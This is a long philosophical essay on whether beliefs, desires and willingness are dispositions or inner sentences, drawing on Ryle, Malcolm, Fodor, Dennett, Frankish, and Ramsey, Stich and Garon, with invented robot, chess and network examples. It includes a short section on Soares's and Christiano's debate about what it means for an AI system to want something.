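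According to the encyclopedia, Malcolm argued in 1977 that many different actions can count as wanting to catch the bus. A man may look up the time and finish his breakfast at leisure, run out of the house in a panic, shout to his wife to stop the driver, telephone the bus company, or pray that the bus is late. Malcolm used this to argue that wanting has no common essence that could be divided into parts and matched with parts of the brain. But the example also shows that the want isn't any one of these actions, since the man could have had the same want and done something else.

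Stephen Stich's *Do Animals have beliefs* gives an account of everyday psychology in which beliefs and desires are functional states, which means roughly that we identify them by their causes and effects. An animal that goes without food acquires a desire for it, and the desire generally grows stronger over time. A dog's desire for food can combine with a belief about where a bone is to produce a further desire. These states are lasting, and the account does not require the dog to put them into words. So one can accept Malcolm's distinction between thinking and having the thought but still reject his claim that a belief is not a source of behaviour.

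A middle position is that a belief can explain behavior without being an event. "The cup broke because it was fragile" is a real explanation, since it implies that a sturdier cup would have survived the same knock, but fragility isn't an event that happened just before the knock. The dog's belief could explain its barking in the same way, while seeing the cat go up the trunk set the barking off. Something in the material makes a cup fragile, and presumably something in the dog's brain makes it ready to bark at that tree and not at the next one.

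Malcolm would have resisted this last step. In 1984 he argued that beliefs and intentions lack what he called genuine duration. A brain state might last 8.1 seconds, but it makes no ordinary sense to time an intention like that, so he concluded that an intention can't be a brain state. According to the encyclopedia, however, one can sometimes date the loss of an ability exactly, for example after a blow to the head, and scientists often revise everyday concepts. Malcolm's argument works best against the view that an intention is a passing event in the brain. A lasting change in the brain could still enable a person to keep an intention for months.

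### The regress of prior reasoning

Ryle (1949) has a more general argument against looking for an inner event behind every intelligent act. *The Concept of Mind* attacks what he calls the intellectualist legend, the theory that people act intelligently only if they first consider what to do. On this theory, a person "must preach to himself before he can practise", so a chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook by it, and a chess player would have to run through the rules and tactical maxims before each move.

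1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an earlier inner act guided it, in which the agent considered a suitable rule or maxim.
2. Considering a maxim is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. Stupid considering would not make the act that follows it intelligent, so the considering has to be intelligent too.
4. By the first step, a still earlier act of considering must have guided it, and another one before that, without end.
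5. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before doing anything, but people do act intelligently, so the supposition in the first step is false.

For Ryle, the regress arises both in choosing a maxim and in applying it. A man who sees someone drowning could recall any of thousands of maxims, including a recipe or a rule of logic, and he needs good sense to pick the relevant one. He also needs good sense to apply it, because a maxim can't cover every detail of a case. For example, a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by agreeing with Clausewitz's principles of strategy.

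Ryle also gives everyday evidence. A witty person can make good jokes and spot bad ones without being able to state a recipe for them, and people avoided fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of correct reasoning. When a clown trips on purpose, the spectators admire what they see him do, not a second performance in his head. A clumsy man might trip in exactly the same way without exercising the clown's skill. A camera can't record the skill separately because, according to Ryle, a skill is a disposition and not an event, even a hidden one.

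Ryle holds that silent speech is neither necessary nor sufficient for thinking. A boy who does a sum aloud or on paper may reason as carefully as one who does it in his head. A person can also repeat jingles inwardly, or babble in delirium, without thinking about anything. He answers Plato that silence is a convenience thinkers have to learn, as children learn to read under their breath after they can read aloud.

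Ryle admits that people often plan before they act, and that a chess player may need time to do so. The regress shows only that intelligent action can't always depend on earlier intelligent thought. So calling a move clever doesn't imply that the player reasoned it out to herself first. How often people reason beforehand is an empirical question.

One can also avoid the argument by rejecting its second step. A chess program compares two scores and keeps the higher one. It makes no sense to call that comparison shrewd or silly, so nothing more intelligent has to guide it, and the regress stops there. Ryle's argument therefore doesn't refute theories on which intelligent acts result from many steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as Fodor's theory of an inner code.

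### The regress of acts of will

The word "willing" can suggest an inner act too. According to the theory Ryle calls the doctrine of volitions, a man pulls a trigger voluntarily if an act of will, or volition, makes his finger move. Ryle asks whether the act of will was itself voluntary. If it was not, the man couldn't help willing to pull the trigger, and it would be absurd to call the pulling voluntary. If it was, then by the same theory an earlier act of will must have produced it, and so on forever.

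The theory was supposed to cover the mental things people do voluntarily, such as concentrating on their algebra, so a defender can't easily answer that only bodily movements need acts of will behind them. If a defender says instead that "voluntary" and "involuntary" don't apply to acts of will, Ryle replies that "virtuous" and "wicked" presumably don't apply to them either, which would embarrass moralists who base praise and blame on the will.

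That reply is not decisive. A signature makes a contract valid without itself having to be signed. Perhaps an act of will likewise makes a movement voluntary without itself having to come from another act of will. If so, Ryle has shown that "voluntary" can't mean "produced by a voluntary act of will", with "voluntary" used in the same sense both times, but he hasn't shown that there are no acts of will.

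He then relies more on how people judge whether an act was voluntary. Nobody can witness another person's acts of will, so if the theory were true, a judge could only guess whether a defendant had acted voluntarily. Yet parents, teachers and magistrates regularly settle such questions, and they did so before they had heard of volitions. They don't need to ask what went through the person's mind. When a boy has tied a granny knot instead of a reef knot, they find out whether he had learned to tie reef knots, whether he usually got them right, and whether anything prevented him this time, such as numb fingers. A boy who is late because his bus broke down, and who ran the rest of the way, has a good excuse.

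Ryle accepts that people sometimes choose, make up their minds, or grit their teeth before going to the dentist, and that these are real episodes. But most voluntary acts don't follow any indecision, and a person can resolve to get out of bed and then stay in it. A strong-willed person sticks to difficult tasks, whether or not they made a resolution to finish them.

When a sailor is at sea, Ryle suggests asking whether he would still be there if he had intended to stay ashore, and whether bad news from home or a coastguard's warning would have kept him in harbour. These questions are about what would have happened in other circumstances, and a person can answer them without knowing of any event in the sailor's mind.

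### Willingness as a disposition to choose

A man may be willing for years to lend his neighbour a ladder without ever thinking about it. He counts as willing because he would say yes if she asked. A system is willing to do something despite a given drawback if it would choose to do it, given the opportunity and information about the drawback. Being willing differs from wanting, since the man need not want to lend his ladder, and from being able, since he is also able to refuse but would not.

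An invented example makes this exact. A robot is standing in a field, some way from its charging dock. It values reaching the dock at 100 units of charge, and it has a 0.8 chance of getting there. The trip uses up the same charge whether or not it succeeds, and staying put costs nothing and gains nothing. If the trip costs *c* units, the expected gain from setting out is

0.8 × 100 − *c* = 80 − *c*.

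The robot breaks even on a trip that uses 80 units of energy, and we can suppose that it goes whenever it doesn't expect a loss. If the trip would use 81 units, the robot expects to lose one unit and stays where it is, even though its battery holds 120 units and it could make the trip.

Three quite different designs would give the robot this limit.

| Design | Trip costs 80 | Trip costs 81 | Where the value of 100 shows |
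|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit calculation | works out 0.8 × 100 − 80 = 0 and goes | works out −1 and stays | as a number in memory |
| Stored table | finds the entry for a chance of 0.8 and a cost of 80, which is "go" | finds the entry "stay" | only in the pattern of the entries |
| Trained network | works out 50 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 = 0.25 and goes, since the result is above zero | works out −0.25 and stays | in the ratio of the weights, 50 to 0.5 |

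The stored table covers every whole-number cost from 0 to 200 and every chance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 2,211 entries. The network is the smallest possible, with two weights and a constant that training on past decisions might produce. At a chance of 0.6, all three robots would spend up to 60 units and refuse at 61.

So "It is willing to spend up to 80 units to reach the dock" is true of all three designs. Only the first explicitly calculates what the robot would gain or lose by going. The second calculates nothing when it acts, although somebody had to produce the entries beforehand. The third does a little arithmetic using a rule that nobody wrote. None of them uses words, and all three have the same limit even while idle.

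The robots would differ if someone changed their task. Suppose the dock became worth 150 units, so the limit at a 0.8 chance of arriving should be 120. An engineer would change one number in the first robot, 275 entries in the second, and one weight in the third, from 50 to 75. If the chance were 0.85, the second robot would have no entry for it. The statement about willingness gives the correct limit within a range, but anyone who wants to modify the robot also needs to know how it produces that limit.

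Human willingness is sometimes less settled than this. A woman asked whether she would be willing to move abroad may say that she has to think about it. If she decides a week later that she would, it seems wrong to say that she had been willing all along because she was going to say yes. So the definition has to cover only what someone would choose now, without first having to make up her mind. Under this definition, deliberation can make a person willing, and she stays willing after it ends.

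Malcolm would probably have refused to apply any of this to robots. According to the encyclopedia, he argued in 1968 that if all human behaviour had sufficient mechanical causes, people would have no intentions or desires. He also rejected defining intentions as mere dispositions to behave. In his view, anyone who asserts that all behaviour is mechanical refutes himself, because his words have meaning only if he intends something by them. The paradox is not obvious, according to the encyclopedia, since intentions might exist as states of a machine. If they can, the mechanical causes of a robot's behaviour do not rule out its being willing.

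### Deliberate action without deliberation

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy proposes a test for machines much like Ryle's questions about the sailor. An output counts as a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. "Deliberate" here means "on purpose", so the test doesn't require any deliberation beforehand. When the robot sets off at a cost of 80, its departure is deliberate because it wouldn't have left if it had intended to stay in the field. If its brakes fail and it rolls downhill into the dock, its arrival isn't deliberate, because it would have ended up there whatever it intended.

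It is unclear what changing only the intention would mean. If the robot's makers had meant it to stay in the field, they might also have given it a smaller battery. McCarthy judges such statements within an approximate theory, a simplified model whose quantities can vary one at a time. In his abstract example, *u* = *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), with *f*(1, 1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 1, 1) = 5. When *x*, *y* and *z* are all 1, it is true within the theory that if *x* were 2, *u* would be 5. If changing *x* in the real world would also change *y*, that is a reason to doubt the theory, but the calculation within it is still correct.

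He thinks people ordinarily reason the way two ski instructors might about a student's fall. One says the student wouldn't have fallen if he had bent his knees, and the other blames the way he distributed his weight. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that the first instructor was right. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing, and neither has to imagine a whole alternative world in which the student did something else.

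The theory of the robot contains a goal, a chance of success and a cost. Changing the goal while keeping the other two fixed gives the result "stay". An engineer could make this change at a particular place in the memory of the robot that calculates. The robot with the stored table has no such place, so its separate "goal" exists only in the observer's theory. McCarthy accepts this, writing that a useful concept like deliberate action may seem to vanish if one tries to define it by complete states of the world. The drawback is that a verdict depends on which theory the observer has adopted, and people can disagree about that. McCarthy would have them argue about the choice of theory separately, on the evidence for the theory as a whole.

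McCarthy saw his project partly as an attempt to define mental qualities by the states of a machine, which Ryle said nobody could or should do. He thought Ryle had implicitly assumed that any such definition must refer to the state of the world rather than to an approximate theory. But both decide whether an act was on purpose by asking what would have happened if things had been different.

McCarthy was less sure what an intention is. He was inclined to say that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. But he preferred to make this one axiom among several, so that it gives a sufficient condition for intending rather than a full definition. He notes that the philosopher David Armstrong wanted to add an element of servo-mechanism, a system that corrects its own errors. In Armstrong's sense, a system that intends an action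 is committed to performing it by one means or another.

### Wanting in the "behaviorist sense"

In 2023, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defined wanting in terms of this kind of persistence. He wrote that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He made no claim about the system's internal states or whether they resemble a human feeling of desire. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably begin to talk about its goals if it managed to spit out oranges, crawl to the pantry, fill itself with apples and plug itself in.

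Wanting in this sense comes in degrees and covers a limited range of obstacles. A robot that stops permanently at the first fallen branch hardly wants to reach its dock, whereas one that goes around the branch, waits for a gate to open and tries another path when the first one floods wants it much more. A chess program steers towards checkmate from a huge number of positions, but it does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. We can say it wants to win if we add that it only works around obstacles created by moves on the board.

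Soares used the definition to answer people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much. AI systems at the time also did badly at long projects, and he claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Long projects keep going wrong in a complicated world, he argued, so whatever finishes one must keep returning to its target. He called the connection almost tautological. He added that a system's target need not be the one its makers trained it for. Early humans, for instance, wanted good meals and their friends' admiration, and pursuing these tended to leave them with many descendants until later humans invented contraception.

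Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, replied that a system may be good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" without wanting X. If someone asks it about Y instead, it will plan just as skilfully for Y. Christiano agreed that prompted language models already worked around obstacles and so met Soares's definition. But a user can change what such a system "wants" by typing a different prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous rely on wants that people can't control or test so easily, and Christiano accused Soares of switching from one meaning of "want" to the other.

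Suppose the robot contains a planner of the kind Christiano describes. The planner gives a good route to the dock or into the ditch, depending on the query, but by itself it isn't disposed to bring about either outcome. A locksmith may likewise know the best way into every house in the street without wanting to burgle any of them. Now add a simple program that queries the planner once a minute for a route to the dock and follows it. The whole robot will get to the dock past many obstacles, so it wants to get there in Soares's sense, although its planner does not.

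Deliberation and wanting can therefore each occur without the other. The planner works out consequences but doesn't want to reach the dock. The robot with the stored table is willing to give something up to get there, even though it doesn't work out any consequences.

A state that lasts only until the next prompt can still be called a want, since many human wants are just as easily given up. Someone who wants coffee may happily switch to tea when a friend suggests it, but she did want coffee. Christiano's point is stronger against the inference that a system that pursues a target under a certain instruction would keep pursuing it, or resist a change, once the instruction is gone.

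### Thoughts that do occur to us

Dispositions don't obviously account for everything people call thinking. A woman on a bus suddenly thinks "I left the oven on" and gets off at the next stop. She has become disposed to hurry home, but something also happened to her at a particular time, apparently in words. Ryle allows for such episodes and shows that intelligence and wanting don't depend on them, but he leaves open what they contribute when they occur.

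Frankish replies that people have two kinds of belief. The basic kind is a disposition of the whole system, like a character trait such as conscientiousness. Dennett's intentional stance picks out this kind, which people share with other animals. The second kind, which Frankish calls superbelief, is a commitment to treat something as a premise in explicit, conscious reasoning, which people usually conduct in inner speech. For example, a shopper who has accepted that she should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a certain brand of crackers contains it concludes that she should avoid the crackers, and leaves them on the shelf. Superdesires are commitments to treat certain outcomes as goals. Frankish suggests that when parents urge a child to decide what she wants, they are urging her to form a superdesire.

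He developed the idea from Dennett's notion of opinions, which are attitudes to sentences. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, a character reads out from a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdichev. Dennett never forgot the sentence and would bet on it in a quiz, but he says his state of mind about it is nothing like the beliefs he gets from looking around, which nobody has put into words. An opinion of this sort may affect only what a person says, while superbeliefs also guide what she does, as with the crackers.

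Superbeliefs depend on basic beliefs. To have the superbelief that the crackers contain monosodium glutamate is to have a basic belief that one has committed oneself to using this as a premise. So the sentence that runs through the shopper's head is an episode, but the commitment behind it is a standing state that lasts after she leaves the shop. Frankish also holds that people need non-conscious abilities to decide which premises to accept and whether to act on a conclusion. This gives him an answer to Ryle's regress, because explicit reasoning ultimately relies on skills that don't require more explicit reasoning.

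On this account, Malcolm's dog has a basic belief about the cat and no superbelief. Frankish also credits a chess computer with a basic desire to play chess. By contrast, he argues that language models have the machinery for explicit reasoning in sentences but lack the more basic abilities that would put it to use. He thinks their only desire is to play what he calls the chat game, which means giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. He denies that they want to inform or persuade anyone, because they have no needs that communication could satisfy.

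That last argument seems to conflict with his account of desire. If a desire is a pattern in how a system responds, a lack of needs may be a reason to expect few desires, but it can't rule out a desire that shows in the system's behaviour. His chess computer has no needs either. By Soares's definition, a language model that kept trying to persuade someone despite many different obstacles would want to persuade them, whatever its needs.

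The two kinds of belief also don't cover every thought that comes to mind. The words "I could drop my keys in the river" may go through a man's head as he crosses a bridge. He doesn't adopt them as a premise for anything, and he keeps a firm grip on the keys. He has had the thought, in Malcolm's sense, but he doesn't want to drop the keys.

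## The view that beliefs and desires are sentences in an inner code

Fodor holds that any belief or desire that takes part in someone's thinking involves a sentence in an inner code, which nobody hears. These sentences differ from the words that go through the man's head on the bridge, which are English and which he notices.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the hypothesis was popular in the late Middle Ages, disappeared in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and came back with Fodor's book *The Language of Thought* (1975). Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of his day assumed an inner code, and that this was a good reason to believe in one.

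### Fodor's two claims

Fodor states the theory exactly in "The Persistence of the Attitudes", the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), which Bermúdez reprints in *Philosophy of Psychology*. His first claim says what an attitude is. For each attitude that an organism could have towards a proposition P, Fodor posits a mental symbol M and a relation R that meet this condition:

M means that P, and the organism has the attitude exactly when it stands in the relation R to M.

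The relation R is computational, meaning that it depends on what the organism's mental machinery does with the symbol. Fodor's shorthand for this is a set of boxes. To believe that it is raining is to have a symbol that means "it is raining" in one's belief box, and to hope so is to have the same symbol in one's hope box. The boxes stand for causal roles and needn't be places in the brain.

On this account, a dog that wants to be outside has a symbol in its desire box that means it is outside. It doesn't need symbols for "I" and "want", because the symbol's place in the desire box is what makes it a desire. So even Fodor doesn't think the dog has to tell itself "I want to go out". He says little about what puts a symbol in one box and not another. If a symbol is in the desire box because it makes the dog head for the door, then his theory relies on dispositions too.

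Fodor's second claim is that mental processes are causal sequences of such symbols. On this view, someone thinks "It's going to rain, so I'll go indoors" when a symbol that means "It's going to rain" causes, in the right way, a symbol that means "I'll go indoors".

*Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought* points out that the theory combines the idea that attitudes are relations to symbols with the idea that these symbols are like sentences. One can accept the first idea without the second. For example, a warning light on a dashboard means that the oil is low, but no part of the light means "oil". According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, being like sentences requires that complex symbols are built from simple ones and that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts.

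### Why the code is not a monologue

Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, writes that the brains of people who say they don't "think in words" could well use the code, and so could those of chimpanzees, which can't speak any language. A human infant, who can't speak either, could also have it. Nobody can tell by introspection whether they have the code, since it is a silent medium for the computations that psychologists posit.

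Fodor's picture of someone tying a shoe shows how little sentences in an inner code resemble talking to oneself. A little man in the head fetches a book entitled *Tying One's Shoes* and reads "Take the left free end of the shoelace in the left hand". He calls a foreman, whose workers search the visual input for traces of shoelace and send out orders to bend the fingers. Each job breaks down into simpler ones until only mindless operations remain, such as copying or deleting a symbol, so the little man isn't a second mind. The person may want to tie the shoe, but she has no thoughts about searching for traces of shoelace. If the theory is right, her nervous system processes many symbols that don't correspond to anything she believes or wants.

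The theory also makes a bolder claim than any about inner speech. As *A Defense of Intentional Realism* (Klempner, 1997) explains it, a scientist with a suitable brain scanner and enough knowledge of psychology could point to a particular part of someone's brain and truthfully say, "That's his belief that snow is white."

Fodor allows for standing beliefs, which are beliefs that are not currently active. A sleeper who believes that Paris is the capital of France need only be disposed to produce the symbol. Fodor suggests that a person's standing beliefs are whatever follows from her active beliefs by the principles of inference she accepts. This is too generous, since someone thinking about the axioms of arithmetic would then believe theorems that no mathematician has yet proved. Fodor can accept a loose definition because he thinks that standing beliefs cause nothing until they become active.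 But even on his theory, someone can want something for months without any sentence of the inner code occurring in her for most of that time.

### Thoughts built from parts

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Fodor took two of his arguments from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had applied them to language. The first is that thought is productive, meaning that there seems to be no limit to the new thoughts a person can have. You have probably never considered whether a dog could chase a postman around a blue piano, but you understand the thought at once. A finite brain can do this if it builds thoughts from reusable parts.

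Suppose a creature has symbols for ten individuals and five relations, such as chasing and feeding. With these fifteen symbols and one rule for combining them, it can form 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 thoughts in which one individual does something to another. If it also has a symbol for "and", it can join any two of these thoughts, in either order, to form 450 × 450 = 202,500 more. Storing each thought separately would take far more memory.

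However, nobody lives long enough to have infinitely many thoughts, and a sceptic can say that our capacity is merely very large. Klempner reports that Fodor therefore preferred to rely on his second argument, that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Anna is chasing Ben can also think that Ben is chasing Anna. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book may be able to say "The dog is chasing the cat" but not the reverse. People who know a language are never in that position. Fodor thinks the two abilities go together because both thoughts contain the same three parts in a different arrangement. He admits that he accepts this explanation "for want of an alternative account".

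Klempner agrees that our capacities to believe and desire are systematic but denies that we need an inner code to explain this. She thinks, like Dennett, that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave in certain ways, and she argues that this is consistent with systematicity. That may be true, but it's a weaker claim than Fodor's. A creature disposed to chase smaller animals and flee larger ones behaves differently when it is chasing and when it is being chased, but listing these two dispositions doesn't explain why creatures that have one tend to have the other. Fodor's theory does explain this, because sentences have reusable parts, although something other than a sentence might have them too.

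The argument from systematicity applies to animals only to the extent that their thoughts are systematic too. A dog might recognise that it is chasing the cat but be unable to think of the cat as chasing the postman. In that case, the argument would not support the idea that the dog has an inner code.

### Reasoning by shape

Fodor's favourite argument concerns reasoning. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father causes him to believe that somebody killed his father. The first belief is also a good reason for the second, because the second must be true if the first is. Fodor asks how a physical process could reliably conform to such logical relations.

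He answers that a machine can follow the meanings of symbols by reacting only to their shapes. Suppose a machine stores these two strings.

- IF SNOW THEN LATE
- SNOW

One of the machine's rules applies whenever it holds a string of the form IF X THEN Y and also holds X by itself. The machine then writes down Y, in this case LATE. It needs no information about trains or weather, and it would do the same with IF BLIP THEN BLOP. But if SNOW means there is snow in the mountains and LATE means the train will be late, the rule never leads from true strings to a false one. Fodor compares the form of a symbol to the shape of a key, which determines the locks it will open.

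He considers this the one major advance over the theories of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Those theories explained how one thought might lead to another by association, as "snow" may remind someone of a childhood sledge, but they couldn't explain how a train of thought could amount to an argument.

This shows that sentences in an inner code could make a machine reason well, at least in matters that formal logic can handle, but it doesn't rule out other ways of doing so. In 1987, Fodor wrote that every other available theory was known to be false. Since then, engineers have trained neural networks to solve reasoning problems without writing any rules of logic into them. He could reply that training produced an inner code in those networks, but someone would have to find the code in them to show this.

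### Which desire moved her

Fodor also relies on the ordinary assumption that beliefs and desires cause what people do. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give an example in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Alice wants to send some e-mail, which she can do from her office, and to talk to her research assistant, who will be there. Either desire would be enough to make her go to the office, but we assume there is a fact about which of them did so on this occasion. Perhaps she went only to see her assistant, though she would have gone to send e-mail if he had been away.

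If each desire is a separate symbol in Alice's brain, it's easy to see how one could cause her action while the other plays no part. It's harder to tell the two cases apart by describing her dispositions, because she has both desires in each case and would have acted on either. Fodor thinks it would be a disaster to give up the idea that desires cause actions. Klempner quotes him as saying that "it's the end of the world" if his wanting isn't literally responsible for his reaching.

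Jerry Fodor sums up his position as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He means that a belief can cause something only if a symbol with the same content occurs in the process.

### The queen that comes out early

Dennett had already described a difficult case for this view in "A Cure for the Common Code?", his review of Fodor's 1975 book. The designer of a chess program complained to him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting the rival program's play, since an opponent could expect to chase its queen around the board. The program contained many kinds of explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

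*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) reports the philosopher Robert Cummins's explanation of how this could happen. A program might prefer to move its less valuable pieces first and also prefer aggressive moves. Early in the game, aggressive moves are hard to make with the less valuable pieces, so the program tends to bring out the more valuable ones.

For example, a chess program might give a move 10 points for each enemy piece or pawn that the moved piece would then attack, and subtract the moved piece's value, which is 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight and 9 for the queen. Both players have opened by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, and the program, playing White, compares its possible next moves.

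| Move | What the moved piece attacks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Queen to h5 | three pawns | 30 − 9 = 21 |
| Queen's pawn forward two squares | one pawn | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Knight to f3 | one pawn | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Pawn from h2 to h3 | nothing | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The queen comes out on the second move. Black can defend the central pawn with a knight and then drive the queen away with another pawn, just as the designer predicted. The rule doesn't refer to the queen in particular or to the early part of the game, and if anything, it counts the queen's high value against moving it. A programmer who wanted to fix this would find no instruction to delete, but she could change the rule to subtract five times the value of the piece instead, so that the queen move would score −15 and the advance of the queen's pawn 5.

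Fodor accepts the example. He adds that none of the rules a machine follows has to be written down inside it, because engineers can always build the same rule into the wiring. Some rules must be in the wiring, or the machine would do nothing when someone switched it on, like a blackboard with instructions on it. This is also how he escapes Ryle's regress, since the machine needn't consult a rule about how to apply its rules.

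Fodor defends the theory by limiting it to what he calls core cases, in which having the thought is a step in a mental process. Similarly, chemists can say that water is H₂O even though the Charles River contains much else, because they have independent grounds for saying that the river is impure. The thought "Better get the queen out early" is never a step in the chess program's processing, so the theory doesn't require a symbol for it. But the program does compute with representations of the board, both as it is and as it might become. Fodor says his theory would be false of the machine if those representations were not explicit.

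This answer saves the theory but limits what it covers. Dennett has shown that someone can truthfully and usefully say what a program thinks even when no symbol in it has that content. Fodor can reply that the ascription describes a tendency, and that to explain why the queen went to h5 on this move we have to mention the positions the program compared. Both are right about the invented program. But a speaker usually can't tell from a machine's behaviour whether her ascription is a core case. She would have to look at the program or, with a dog, know far more about its brain than anyone does. So "It thinks it should get its queen out early" can be true without a matching sentence inside, even if some other ascription needs one to be true.

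Fodor could insist that ascribing beliefs and desires outside the core cases explains nothing. Chandler suggests Dennett might reply that an organism may tacitly want an outcome if one of its traits has the function of bringing that outcome about, even though no inner state represents it. For example, some fungi strangle roundworms that brush against them, and we can explain this by saying that the fungus wants to eat the worm. Chandler adds that this account doesn't imply that planets believe Kepler's laws, because their orbits have no function.

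This probably doesn't cover the chess program, though Chandler applies it there and says that the program wants its queen out. The designer was pointing out a weakness. In the invented version, the function of the scoring rule is to find aggressive moves, and the early queen is a side effect. If wants depend on function, this program doesn't want its queen out early, yet the ascription predicts its play as well as before. A tendency can explain a pattern of moves even if nobody intended it, so Dennett doesn't need to appeal to function here.

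### The recent defence and its critics

In 1987, Fodor called his theory the only proposal of its kind. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) make a more modest claim in *The best game in town*. They survey evidence from research on perception, child development, animals, social psychology and computational models of cognition, and conclude that one format "that routinely crops up" is the language of thought. Their title allows for other formats.

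*The best game in town* replaces the general idea of a sentence-like symbol with six properties that researchers can look for separately. The thought that the black dog isn't chasing the cat illustrates four of them.

- Discrete constituents: the symbol for "black" is a separate part, and removing it leaves the rest intact.
- Role-filler independence: the symbol for the dog is the same whether the dog is chasing or being chased.
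- Predicate-argument structure: the thought applies a relation, chasing, to two individuals.
- Logical operators: the thought contains a symbol for "not".

Splitting the hypothesis into separate properties makes it easier to test but harder to refute. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues treat the properties as a cluster that tends to occur together, so a format with most but not all of them can still count as a language of thought.

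*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published about thirty commentaries with the paper. One of them, *Language-of-thought hypothesis* (2023), replies that the hypothesis is only a source of models, which are "always wrong, sometimes useful". On this view, a sentence-like model may be a convenient abstract description of a process that doesn't fully meet the requirements for a language of thought. The commentary objects that the survey mostly shows how one *can* interpret experiments in terms of such a code. It finds only one case, a study of human concept learning, with an explicit argument that this interpretation beats the others. This is a serious objection to the word "best", because calling a hypothesis the best requires comparing it with its rivals.

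Hartshorne and his co-authors are more sympathetic. They agree that language-like representations are "part of the best game in town", but argue that one can't understand them apart from the rest of the mind. They see the survey as a reaction to the view, revived by the success of deep neural networks, that minds learn nearly everything from experience.

In *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, their reply to the commentaries, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) describe their view as open to correction by later experiments. Researchers adopt a working hypothesis to see where it leads. It would be strange if every dog owner who said that her dog wanted to go out were already committed to the language-of-thought hypothesis.

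### Attitudes without a code

Ramsey, Stich and Garon accept much of what Fodor says about ordinary psychology, but they draw a conclusion he would reject. They argue that we ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states, each with its own content and effects. They call this propositional modularity. When Henry wakes from a nap, he may have forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. When Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used what he knows about the hotel but not what he knows about the trains.

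Storing each belief as a separate item doesn't require an inner code. Ramsey and colleagues mention older models of memory in which each belief is a string of symbols, and models in which it is a labelled point in a network, linked to the concepts it involves. In both, someone could remove one belief without changing the others.

The threat comes from connectionist networks, which store what they have learned in the strengths of connections between simple units. In some of these networks, every connection helps to store many facts. A tiny invented network for Henry, with one weight for each of four words, shows the difficulty. The weights are 1 for "keys", 1 for "milk", 1 for "refrigerator" and −3 for "ignition". To answer whether a thing is in a certain place, the network adds the weight for the thing to the weight for the place. A positive sum means yes, a negative sum means no, and zero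 means that it has no answer. During the nap, the weight for "keys" changes from 1 to −1.

| Question | Before the nap | After the nap |
|---|---|---|
| Are the keys in the refrigerator? | 1 + 1 = 2, yes | −1 + 1 = 0, doesn't know |
| Are the keys in the ignition? | 1 − 3 = −2, no | −1 − 3 = −4, no |
| Is the milk in the refrigerator? | 1 + 1 = 2, yes | 1 + 1 = 2, yes |
| Is the milk in the ignition? | 1 − 3 = −2, no | 1 − 3 = −2, no |

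The network has lost one belief and kept the other three. But no part of it was the belief that the keys are in the refrigerator, because the weight that changed also helped to answer the question about the ignition. When the network answers the first question, it uses a weight that also helps to store a fact about the milk, so it isn't clear what it would mean for its belief about the milk to be active.

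Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if human memory works like the networks they have in mind, there are no beliefs. They do not claim that it does, and they say that anyone who finds the conclusion absurd can treat it as an argument against the networks. One can also avoid the conclusion by denying that belief requires separate inner items. Ramsey and colleagues observe that a new theory can correct an old one without doing away with the things the old one described. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concluded that there were no planets. By contrast, chemists gave up caloric, the fluid that was supposed to carry heat, because nothing in the new theory was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that telling the two kinds of case apart is a judgement call. Henry's network still gives the right answers about the milk and stops giving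 one about the keys, so beliefs look more like planets here than like caloric.

Chalmers writes that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought, even if it is a connectionist network that nobody built around beliefs and desires. If humans turned out to be such systems, he says, we would still explain one another by what we believe and want. He refers readers to Ramsey, Stich and Garon for the contrary view but doesn't answer their argument in detail.

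His account of what gives a state its content provides part of an answer. On many theories, a state's content depends on the information it carries, how the system uses it, or both. An inner state might represent cats because cats normally cause it and because it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Similarly, a system wants something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Neither condition requires the state to be a sentence, so a pattern spread over thousands of units could meet them, as could a string of symbols.

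However, they don't explain how to tell which of Alice's desires moved her, and the evidence from networks on this point is mixed. In 2022, Meng and colleagues located the part of the language model GPT-J that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". By changing that part, researchers could make the model answer "Rome" and advise flying to Rome to see the tower. This looks like altering a single belief. But according to Chalmers, the altered model didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called". A person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome would normally complete both sentences correctly by that belief, so the researchers seem to have changed something narrower than a belief.

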